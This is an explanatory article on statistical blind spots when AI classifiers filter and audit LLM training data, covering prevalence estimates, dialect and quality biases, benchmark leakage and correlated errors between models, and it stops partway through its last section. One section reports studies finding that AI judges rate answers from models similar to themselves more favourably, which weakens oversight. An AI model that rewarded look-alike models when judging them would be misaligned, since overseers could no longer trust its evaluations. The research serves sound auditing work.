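# Statistical blind spots when AI classifiers audit AI training data

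## What does it mean for an AI classifier to audit training data?

Large language models learn from billions of documents, most of them copied from the public web. The web contains spam, abuse, pornography and instructions for making weapons, and developers try to remove such material from the data before training. There are far too many documents for people to read, so developers rely on classifiers, which are programs that give each document a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", or a score, such as a grade from 0 to 5 for educational value.

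An audit estimates how much unwanted material a dataset holds, or what a filter removed or missed. Audits face the same problem of scale, and developers often solve it the same way, by having another AI model check the first one's work. How useful that check is depends on which mistakes the two models make, which depends in part on how the filter was made.

### From web crawl to training data

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that began in 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in unusual detail one way to turn it into a finished dataset. They took 96 snapshots, extracted the text, dropped pages from blocklisted adult sites, and kept the pages that a small language-recognition model scored as English. They then applied rules on text quality and repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces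 of words). Removing near-duplicate pages within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and a final round of rules left 15 trillion. One of those final rules discards any page where 12% or fewer of the lines end in a punctuation mark.

Such rules take little compute, but they test a page's form and not its meaning. Word lists get somewhat closer to meaning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon from a corpus. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on such topics, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. They flagged any document with at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the main training corpus. On a mixed test set, the list flagged 98% of the documents it should have, but more than half of the documents it flagged were false positives.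 For part of the data, the team therefore ran the flagged documents through a small text classifier, which classified nearly half of them as harmless.

Small classifiers do much of the filtering in current pipelines. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes fastText, a very fast program that scores text by its words and short phrases, as the prevailing choice. These classifiers learn from examples, and *propella-1* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting them. Developers can take text they already trust, such as Wikipedia, and train the classifier to tell it from random web pages. Or they can ask a large language model to rate a sample of pages and train the small classifier to reproduce the ratings.

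To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They trained a small model on 410,000 of the grades, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. They used the small model to save money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about $46 million, and FineWeb-Edu is less than a tenth of FineWeb. Researchers have since used the same method for other languages. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German version with ratings from Mistral-Small-24B, and AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, built an Arabic one with ratings from Qwen2.5-72B.

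### Filter, rater and auditor

A filter is a classifier whose score determines whether a document stays in the training data. A rater grades documents, often to train a filter that takes less compute to run. An auditor provides labels used to check the filter or the finished dataset. Developers often don't keep these jobs separate, and nothing in the pipeline requires them to.

FineWeb-Edu is a mild case. Its filter has an F1 score of 82%, which combines how many of the right pages the filter finds with how many of its finds are right. The test took the remaining 50,000 grades from Llama 3 as the right answers, so the score measures how closely the filter matches Llama 3's grades, and a page that both overrated counted as a success. Separate evidence suggests that the filter is useful. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 33% for one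 trained on plain FineWeb. But a filter can improve a model and still get whole classes of pages wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write the word list, label some of the documents that trained the second-stage classifier, and label about a quarter of the test documents. The rest of the test set was largely papers that experts had sorted and a smaller Llama model's rewrites of those papers, so the test relied on human judgment for scientific writing but not for ordinary web pages. The web pages in the test set also came only from documents that the word list had flagged, so the test could not reveal harmful pages that the list had missed.

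Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a related difficulty in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They had no labeled documents about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to look for, then scored highest of the classifiers they tried on those documents, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus. When the team added Sonnet as a second stage behind the small model, the combined filter did worse than the small model alone. A language model trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained with no filtering at all. The ranking on synthetic documents therefore did not carry over to the real corpus. The team suspects that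 real web pages differ from the synthetic ones, and also that a prompt is a poor way to convey a subtle definition of harm.

A common remedy is to take the reference labels from a different company's model. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) trained a small model on labels from Qwen2.5-32B, used it to tag 23.6 billion documents, and treated the labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as correct when evaluating it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) judged its safety filters by their agreement with GPT-4o-mini. By that measure, a profanity checker of the kind used in earlier projects found 3% of unsafe documents, while the paper's own combination of two models found 95%. Errors in the reference labels are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but the 95% figure itself is less reliable because one of the two models worked from the same scoring prompt as GPT-4o-mini.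 Models from different companies can also make errors on the same documents, and the stronger this tendency, called error correlation, the less such a comparison can reveal.

These projects do use human labels, but only in small numbers. AlOtaibi and colleagues had people label 100 pages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) also describes using 100 texts to choose among raters. People annotated 50 of them, and the other 50 were translations that kept their scores from FineWeb-Edu's filter, so Llama's ratings of educational value indirectly influenced the choice of a rater for Romanian.

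### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, of which 200,000 are harmful. The prevalence, the true share of documents with the property in question, is 2%. A filter goes over the corpus and removes whatever it flags:

| | Flagged and removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmless | 294,000 | 9,506,000 | 9,800,000 |
| Total | 454,000 | 9,546,000 | 10,000,000 |

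The filter flags 160,000 of the 200,000 harmful documents, so its sensitivity, often called recall, is 80%. It also flags 294,000 of the 9.8 million harmless ones, a false positive rate of 3%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is 160,000 out of 454,000, or 35%.

The filter's precision is only 35%, despite a false positive rate of 3%, because of the low prevalence of harmful documents. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so the few that the filter wrongly flags still outnumber the harmful ones it catches. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same filter would have a precision of 96%. Precision and F1 from a balanced test set therefore give little idea of how the filter will perform on a real corpus.

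Accuracy, the share of all documents that a classifier gets right, is even more misleading. This filter is right about 96.7% of the time, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time. AlOtaibi and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested fastText classifiers for high-quality Arabic text. On 50 human-labeled pages in one text format, two of the classifiers reached 94% and 92% accuracy with an F1 of zero, because neither found any high-quality pages. The reported scores imply that only three of the 50 pages were high-quality.

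A developer could naively audit the corpus in two ways. The first is to take the share of documents the filter flags as an estimate of prevalence. This gives 4.54%, more than twice the true figure. The second is to run the filter again on the documents it kept. It flags none of them, because it has already removed everything it would flag. The dataset therefore appears clean, although 40,000 harmful documents remain, 0.42% of those kept. A different model that missed the same documents would not find them either.

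### Random error and systematic error

The alternative is for people to read some of the documents. They need a random sample, one in which every document has the same chance of selection. Of 1,000 documents drawn this way from the example corpus, about 20 will be harmful, but luck might make it 14 or 27. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. It is a range computed from the sample by a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n* documents, the textbook approximation is

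*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 20 of the 1,000 documents are harmful, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. With 200 out of 10,000, it narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%. This is random error, which shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Reading ten times as many documents makes the interval about a third as wide.

Classifier labels are so cheap that random error almost vanishes. Take a random million documents, let the filter label them, and the interval runs from 4.50% to 4.58%. It is very narrow and nowhere near 2%. The share of documents that a classifier flags tends toward

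sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence),

which in the example is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0454. The size of the sample does not enter into it. More documents only pin down the wrong number more exactly. That is systematic error, and an ordinary confidence interval takes no account of it.

An auditor who knew the filter's true sensitivity and false positive rate could solve the formula for prevalence. But both rates have to be measured against reference labels, which can contain the same errors as the filter's output. Suppose the labels come from a model that misses exactly the 40,000 harmful documents that the filter misses and is otherwise perfect. The auditor would then count 160,000 harmful documents in the corpus and find that the filter caught all of them. The filter's measured sensitivity would be 100%, and the corrected prevalence would be 1.6%.

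### Four things an audit may estimate

The prevalence before filtering, 2% in the example, is the share of the raw data that is harmful. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset should come with a "Data Safety Report Card", which shows how model-assigned safety scores are distributed over a sample of the data and how often phrases from a list of harmful topics occur. The card is useful for comparing datasets, but any errors in the scoring model or the phrase list affect its estimate of how much harmful text a dataset contains.

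The number of harmful documents the model is trained on depends on the prevalence after filtering, which is 0.42% in the example. This prevalence is harder to estimate because a good filter makes the remaining harmful documents rare. A random sample of 1,000 kept documents would contain about four harmful ones.

An audit may also test the filter's sensitivity, which requires checking the documents the filter let through. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their filter had flagged and found the kind of harmful material it was meant to catch. This is evidence of the filter's precision but not of its sensitivity, because the flagged documents would look the same however many harmful ones the filter had missed.

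The fourth target is the removal rate for a given group of texts, such as those in a certain dialect or about certain people. The overall rate in the example is 4.54%, but a filter can remove a far larger share of one group than of another. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web text that mentioned identifiable people. One widely used word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. This is the easiest of the four quantities to measure, because counting removals requires no judgment about harm, but the group labels have to be right. In this experiment they came from software that matched names to Wikidata entries. An auditor would still have to read the sentences to learn whether the list was wrong more often about women or whether more of the sentences about women were in fact abusive.

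## Which documents do filters and raters get wrong?

The known errors of filters and raters tend to occur on text of particular dialects, topics, sources and lengths. Most research on filters cannot fully separate a filter's mistakes from real differences between groups of texts, because researchers have seldom had people label the documents. Many studies use another model's labels as the reference. Others have no reference labels and compare only the average scores of two groups of texts.

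### Dialect

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) traces the first evidence to two 2019 studies of tweets. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets and found racial bias in all five. People had labeled the data in both studies, and Sap's team attributed part of the problem to those labels because annotators labeled fewer of the tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

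In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used such a classifier to filter training data. They scored the documents in C4, a widely used web corpus, with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and trained language models on the documents that scored below a cutoff. The strictest cutoff left 22% of the corpus. By Perspective's scores, the resulting model had a 4% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples, compared with 16% for a model trained on all of C4.

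The team had used Perspective both to select the data and to grade the result, so they also used human annotators, who confirmed that the detoxified models were less toxic on average. After the strongest interventions, however, the annotators often disagreed with the high toxicity scores Perspective still gave. The models had also become worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in those groups' dialects.

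It is less clear how far current filters share this bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how 12 open training corpora and 16 filters treat African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. To find AAL documents, they used a detector, developed on tweets, that estimates the probability that a text is in AAL. The detector labeled 0.18% of documents as AAL in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. C4 has versions with and without a filter that drops pages containing blocklisted words. Their document counts imply that this filter removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those the detector labeled AAL.

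The team used 16 filters to score equal numbers of African American Language and mainstream English documents from RedPajama-v2. The filters included language detectors, toxicity classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's filter and prompts that ask a large model to rate quality. Thirteen gave the mainstream documents higher average scores and so were more likely to keep them. Two of the other three had Wikipedia pages among their training examples of good text.

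The detector that supplied the dialect labels for this result turned out to be unreliable. Three native speakers of AAL read 1,054 texts that it had picked out of C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

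The filter comparison used documents that the detector had scored at 0.8 or higher. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of them were not AAL, and a filter that gives a low score to a string of search terms is working as intended. The supposed AAL documents were also about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, and length alone can affect a quality score. The comparison gives reason to suspect that current filters penalize the dialect, but little idea of how much. Measuring the penalty would require documents that people have labeled for both dialect and quality.

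Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on AAL from three known sources: transcribed conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics, so a text's source affects its score even within one dialect. Transcripts of everyday speech, which most of the filters favored, are rare on the web. The test cannot show a dialect penalty because it included no conversations, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English for comparison.

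### Toxic and harmful text

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted the filtering they describe into eight strategies, such as word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and quality classifiers. They found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also tested seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 web pages each, showing what kinds of text each filter removed.

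It is easy to see what triggered a removal by a word list. The list used for C4 mostly matched sexual words such as "porn" and "nude", which helps explain why it removed more text about women. Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers, pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women, although it was not one of their five most common occupations in the unfiltered samples. A second list, drawn from a database of hate speech, matched quite different text. Its five most frequent matches included "slave", which any history of slavery will contain, and "married to", which is common in biographies.

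Word lists also miss a lot of inappropriate text. Deas and colleagues showed annotators AAL texts that had passed C4's list, and the annotators judged 29% of them inappropriate for a language model to produce, though they agreed little on this question. Many of these texts contained a listed word in a different spelling or with asterisks in place of letters.

The three toxicity classifiers in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test each removed less than 1% of the text, but not the same text. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that fastText flagged, and about 2,900 sentences were flagged by just one of these two. If both aimed to detect the same kind of harm, one of them was wrong about each of those sentences, but there were no human labels to show which. The two may also have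 had different targets, since one detects profanity and the other hate speech. In that case, a developer who picks one is also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without noticing.

The clearest evidence of false positives comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which ran a safety classifier from Maini and colleagues' project over more than a trillion tokens of training data. The classifier graded each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and 1.0% of the documents received a 5. Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded 975 of those. It confirmed 2.7% of them, about 26 documents, and gave 61% a grade of 0 or 1, which the team counts as benign. Typical false positives were records of who owns a web domain, piracy keywords, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. The classifier's middle grades were also too high. Claude lowered the grade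 of 85% of the documents graded 3 and 98% of those graded 4.

Low prevalence accounts for much of this, as in the worked example. If 2.7% of the documents graded 5 are truly severe, then severe documents make up only about 0.03% of the data. At that prevalence, even a 1% false positive rate would produce dozens of false alarms for each severe document found.

Claude produced the reference labels in this audit and may be too lenient. But it would have to be wrong about hundreds of the 975 documents to change the overall result, and source code is hard to mistake for severely harmful text. A more serious gap is that the team regraded only documents with a grade of 3 or higher, so they could not tell how much severe material the classifier had graded 2 or lower.

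The false positives did little damage when the grades were used to choose which documents a model would add a short ethical comment to, because a needless comment on a safety data sheet is harmless. But a developer who filters with the same grades removes the data sheet from the training data.

Misses are easier to count when people write the test cases. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems on hate-speech cases in 11 languages, written or validated by native-speaking experts. Some cases were harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a rebuttal that quotes a hateful remark. Others expressed contempt for a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives results for three systems in four languages. The first is an ordinary toxicity classifier, and the other two are language models trained for moderation, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

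| Language | Toxicity classifier: harmless flagged | Toxicity classifier: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 51.8% | 40.0% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 43.9% | 51.7% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
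| Hindi in Latin script | 57.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard flags few Hindi sentences, whether hateful or not. As a result, it misses more than three quarters of the Hindi hate directed at people, but its false positive rate is lower in Hindi than in any of the other ten languages. Auditors who counted only false positives would wrongly conclude that it serves Hindi speakers best.

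A fairer comparison is how often a system scores a random hateful case higher than a random harmless one, where chance is 50%. In English, Qwen3Guard 8B reaches 84% and PolyGuard 87%, while a much smaller version of Qwen3Guard reaches 73%. In romanized Hindi, all three reach only 54%, although PolyGuard's training covered Hindi. The gap between languages is therefore wider for the larger models. Native speakers labeled the same Hindi cases correctly 92% of the time, averaged over hateful and harmless cases, so the cases are not too ambiguous to classify.

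These percentages do not carry over to a web corpus, because the test cases are short statements chosen to be difficult and developers built the moderation models to judge requests to a chatbot. But a training-data filter that relies on the same surface cues will have trouble with the same kinds of text. The authors are affiliated with a company that builds safety-detection systems, although they tested none of its products.

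Classifiers' errors seem to depend on how familiar a usage is as well as on vocabulary. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Paul Röttger and colleagues tested four English classifiers. The classifiers handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, but were right about only 18% to 40% of the sentences in which members of a group used a slur for themselves in a friendly or proud way. Sabadin and colleagues suggest this is because harmless swearing is common in training data, unlike friendly uses of slurs.

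### Quality

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that quality filtering can increase the share of sentences flagged as toxic. They trained two quality classifiers, one to tell Wikipedia articles from random web pages, and one to do the same with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. The flagged sentences include false positives, such as sentences with "married to", so the true effect on toxic text is uncertain. Still, neither classifier had examples from which to learn that abuse is undesirable, and articulate abuse can otherwise resemble good writing.

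What a classifier of this type does learn depends on how its two sets of examples differ. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the mathematics. If the classifier is ideal and trains on equal numbers of trusted and raw documents, it gives a document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_trusted(*x*) / (*p*_trusted(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where *p*_trusted(*x*) and *p*_web(*x*) are the probabilities of drawing that document from the trusted set and from the raw web. Any difference between the two sets affects the score, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. Suppose that 80% of the trusted documents are short, that only 20% of the web pages are, and that the sets are otherwise alike. A short document then scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and a long one scores 0.2, regardless of what they say.

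The team observed such an effect with OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and AI-written answers that are shorter than typical web pages. A classifier trained with OpenOrca as the trusted set scored shorter documents higher. This bias remained when the team removed the long texts from OpenOrca, and disappeared only when they also chose shorter web pages as the examples of ordinary text. A classifier trained with KnowledgePile as the trusted set did not favor shorter documents, so the error comes from a particular pair of datasets and not from the method in general.

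Nait Saada and colleagues identified only one irrelevant feature, length, but they suspect there are others. Some of their classifiers used questions from a benchmark, a standard test for language models, as the trusted set. Even then, the highest-scoring web pages were not always the most similar to the questions.

The researchers had no human judgments of quality and relied instead on what small language models learned from the selected data. Stricter filtering usually raised the models' benchmark scores, so the classifiers were useful. To find out whether the classifier's scores measure quality in a broader sense, the researchers tested whether training on better documents also makes a model better at predicting worse ones. It mostly did when they made documents worse by shuffling the words, but not when they ranked documents by the classifier's score. They conclude that a high score mainly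 indicates that a document will help with the usual benchmarks.

A filter can also misjudge a long document if it scores only the beginning. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a quality filter for English and French web pages that processes only the first 512 tokens of each document, or roughly 400 words. They trained the filter on 500,000 pages that Llama 3.1 70B had labeled as low, medium or high quality, and tested it against more of Llama's labels. It gave the top label to 5% of the pages that Llama had put in the lowest class. As with FineWeb-Edu, the test measures only agreement with Llama, because people did not check the labels.

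In another experiment, Godey and colleagues planted the documents they were looking for, so they needed no labelers. They took 35 questions from three benchmarks: 15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school math problems), and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They turned each question and its solution into a separate document, hid these among 99,965 web pages from FineWeb, and ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

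A solved exam question is good educational text by most standards, but a model trained on it will do better when the question appears in a test, so the test will overstate the model's ability. The classifier behind DCLM, a widely used open dataset, placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, all of these questions remain, and their share of the data grows about twentyfold. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the benchmark questions high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier did not raise their ranking much.

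The training examples probably explain this. DCLM's classifier learned to recognize both AI-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. These texts closely resemble a question followed by a worked solution. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama was prompted to reward text that would be useful in school. Godey and colleagues instead asked for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, which do not favor an exam format. The experiment used only 35 planted documents, too few to give precise rates, but the correct answer was certain for every one of them, which is rare in this field.

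Real training data shows signs of the same effect. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, filtered its data with the DCLM classifier, whereas those of OLMo 1 had used a classifier trained to recognize textbooks. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions verbatim in OLMo 2's data and 1% in OLMo 1's. The 24% includes some false matches, because questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" occur in many places. The two datasets also differ in more than their filters.

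Leakage of this kind also complicates the evidence for FineWeb-Edu's filter. Part of the evidence that the filter improves models was a higher MMLU score, but its classifier favors MMLU questions. Some of the gain could therefore come from the filter raising the share of leaked questions in the training data, and the score alone doesn't measure how much.

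## Why do different models make the same mistakes?

A second classifier is a useful check only if it is right where the filter is wrong. Filters and raters tend to fail on particular kinds of text, and a second classifier that fails on the same kinds will confirm the filter's mistakes. If classifiers made their mistakes at random, almost any accurate model would work as the check.

### Measuring error correlation

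Suppose that people have labeled 1,000 documents, and that a filter and a checker each get 100 of them wrong:

| | Checker right | Checker wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Filter wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Errors are independent when a mistake by one classifier makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The checker would then be wrong about 10% of the filter's 100 errors, so the two would share 10 errors. In the table they share 60. Error correlation puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones:

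*r* = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *p*₁₂ is the share of documents that both classifiers get wrong. Here *r* is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.56.

Raw agreement would mislead an auditor because it includes documents that both classifiers get wrong. The classifiers in the table agree on 92% of the documents, and the checker catches 40 of the filter's errors. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 82% of the documents, but the checker would catch 90 errors. The agreement expected by chance also rises with accuracy, so two classifiers that are each right 98% of the time agree on 96% of documents even if their errors are independent.

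When harmful documents are rare, it helps to calculate the correlation for them separately, because the harmless ones otherwise dominate it. The filter in the earlier example missed 40,000 of 200,000 harmful documents. A checker with the same 80% sensitivity would flag 32,000 of those 40,000 if the two classifiers' misses were independent, but only 16,000 if the misses had a correlation of 0.5.

### How often language models err together

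*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Each question has three wrong answers, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and harder questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

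In a regression analysis of the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a developer mattered less, at 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A strong model from another company may therefore be a less independent checker than it seems.

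These percentages don't apply to a filter with two labels. If two classifiers both mislabel a document, they must have given it the same label, so they always agree when both are wrong. The team's third experiment is closer to filtering. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd human rating shifts both models' gaps in the same direction.

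Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an earlier measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share that independent errors would give. For the table above, *k* is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), again 0.56. Their own measure, CAPA, has the same form but treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so *c*_obs becomes the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from those probabilities. If every question has *m* options, the agreement expected by chance is

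*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer. With two labels and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so an auditor could apply it to filters.

The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

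They also had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is deserved, because accurate models also resemble a good judge more closely. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). This probably happens because a judge that would make the same mistake as a model marks its wrong answer as right. But the study shows only a correlation, and the team notes that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge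 without making it less capable.

Models of different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on text that people had graded. A decision model writes no text and, much like a filter, gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 96% of the judges' 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong grade. The expected rate for independent errors was about 50%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong grade to comparable items. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%, although on one dataset, essays by language learners, the judges repeated its errors no more often than expected.

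Many of these errors are debatable. In the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Still, sending Jev's less certain cases to one of the three judges helped little in a simulation, beating the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

### Shared labels and examples

Two classifiers trained on the same labels can learn the same mistakes. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a harm filter trained on about 250,000 web pages that a language model had labeled with a single prompt. The labels in its test set came from the same prompt, so the test cannot reveal the labeling model's own mistakes. The test of FineWeb-Edu's filter has the same limitation.

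In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether such a filter's flaws come from the model that rated its training data. Three people rated each of 100 documents from 0 to 5, using the criteria in FineWeb-Edu's prompt. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The model's scores therefore seem too high, and a filter trained on them would learn to score documents too high as well. The size of the gap may not be typical, because the researchers picked documents whose filter scores changed a lot when a model rewrote them.

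Filtering in stages can preserve earlier mistakes. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) trained a small rater on another model's judgments and used it to score 322 million documents from a version of FineWeb-Edu. A second stage like this can remove pages that the first filter wrongly kept, but it cannot recover pages that the first filter wrongly discarded, because it never sees them.

Different filters can also learn from the same trusted text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), for instance, tried Wikipedia as one of the sources for the DCLM dataset's classifier. *AboutMe* (2024) tested how much the choice of trusted text matters by training four classifiers with the same method and the same ordinary web pages, but different trusted text. Classifiers whose trusted text included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites. Those trained on Wikipedia articles tended to give higher scores to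 pages on topics that Wikipedia covers well, such as science and entertainment.

The experiment shows that reference text shapes a filter's preferences, but it doesn't show which preferences are mistakes. Filters built from the same examples can also still differ. The team tested another filter that scores how predictable a page is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Across topics, its average scores had a correlation of 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier. By comparison, four language detectors had an average correlation of 0.87 with one another.

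### Pretraining data and surface cues

Large models train on much of the same public web, and many researchers suspect that this gives them the same misconceptions. This is still conjecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not test them separately. Forecasting errors would correlate in any case, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models from the same company, which also fits the conjecture, but such models share much besides their data.

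The evidence is better for surface cues, which are features of style or format that raise a score whatever the text says. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's filter and two Nvidia filters, which were trained on other large models' ratings. Average scores for the rewritten pages were higher by 0.30 points with FineWeb-Edu's filter and by 0.43 and 0.41 points with Nvidia's. Rewriting moved about 5% to 7% of pages from below the usual cutoff of 3 to above it, depending on the filter.

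An auditor who used one of these filters to check another would tend to miss this mistake. Some of the increase may be justified, since a clearer page can be more educational. The experiment also does not show where the shared preference comes from. The filters learned from different raters, but all three are built on the same small pretrained model.

### Hard items and labeling conventions

Even unrelated models will fail together on items that are hard for every model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used to see how much of the correlation this explains. They used a model from educational testing in which the probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly is

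Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ reflects how easy or hard the item is, *a*ᵢ is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Allowing items to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation between models and turned some of it slightly negative.

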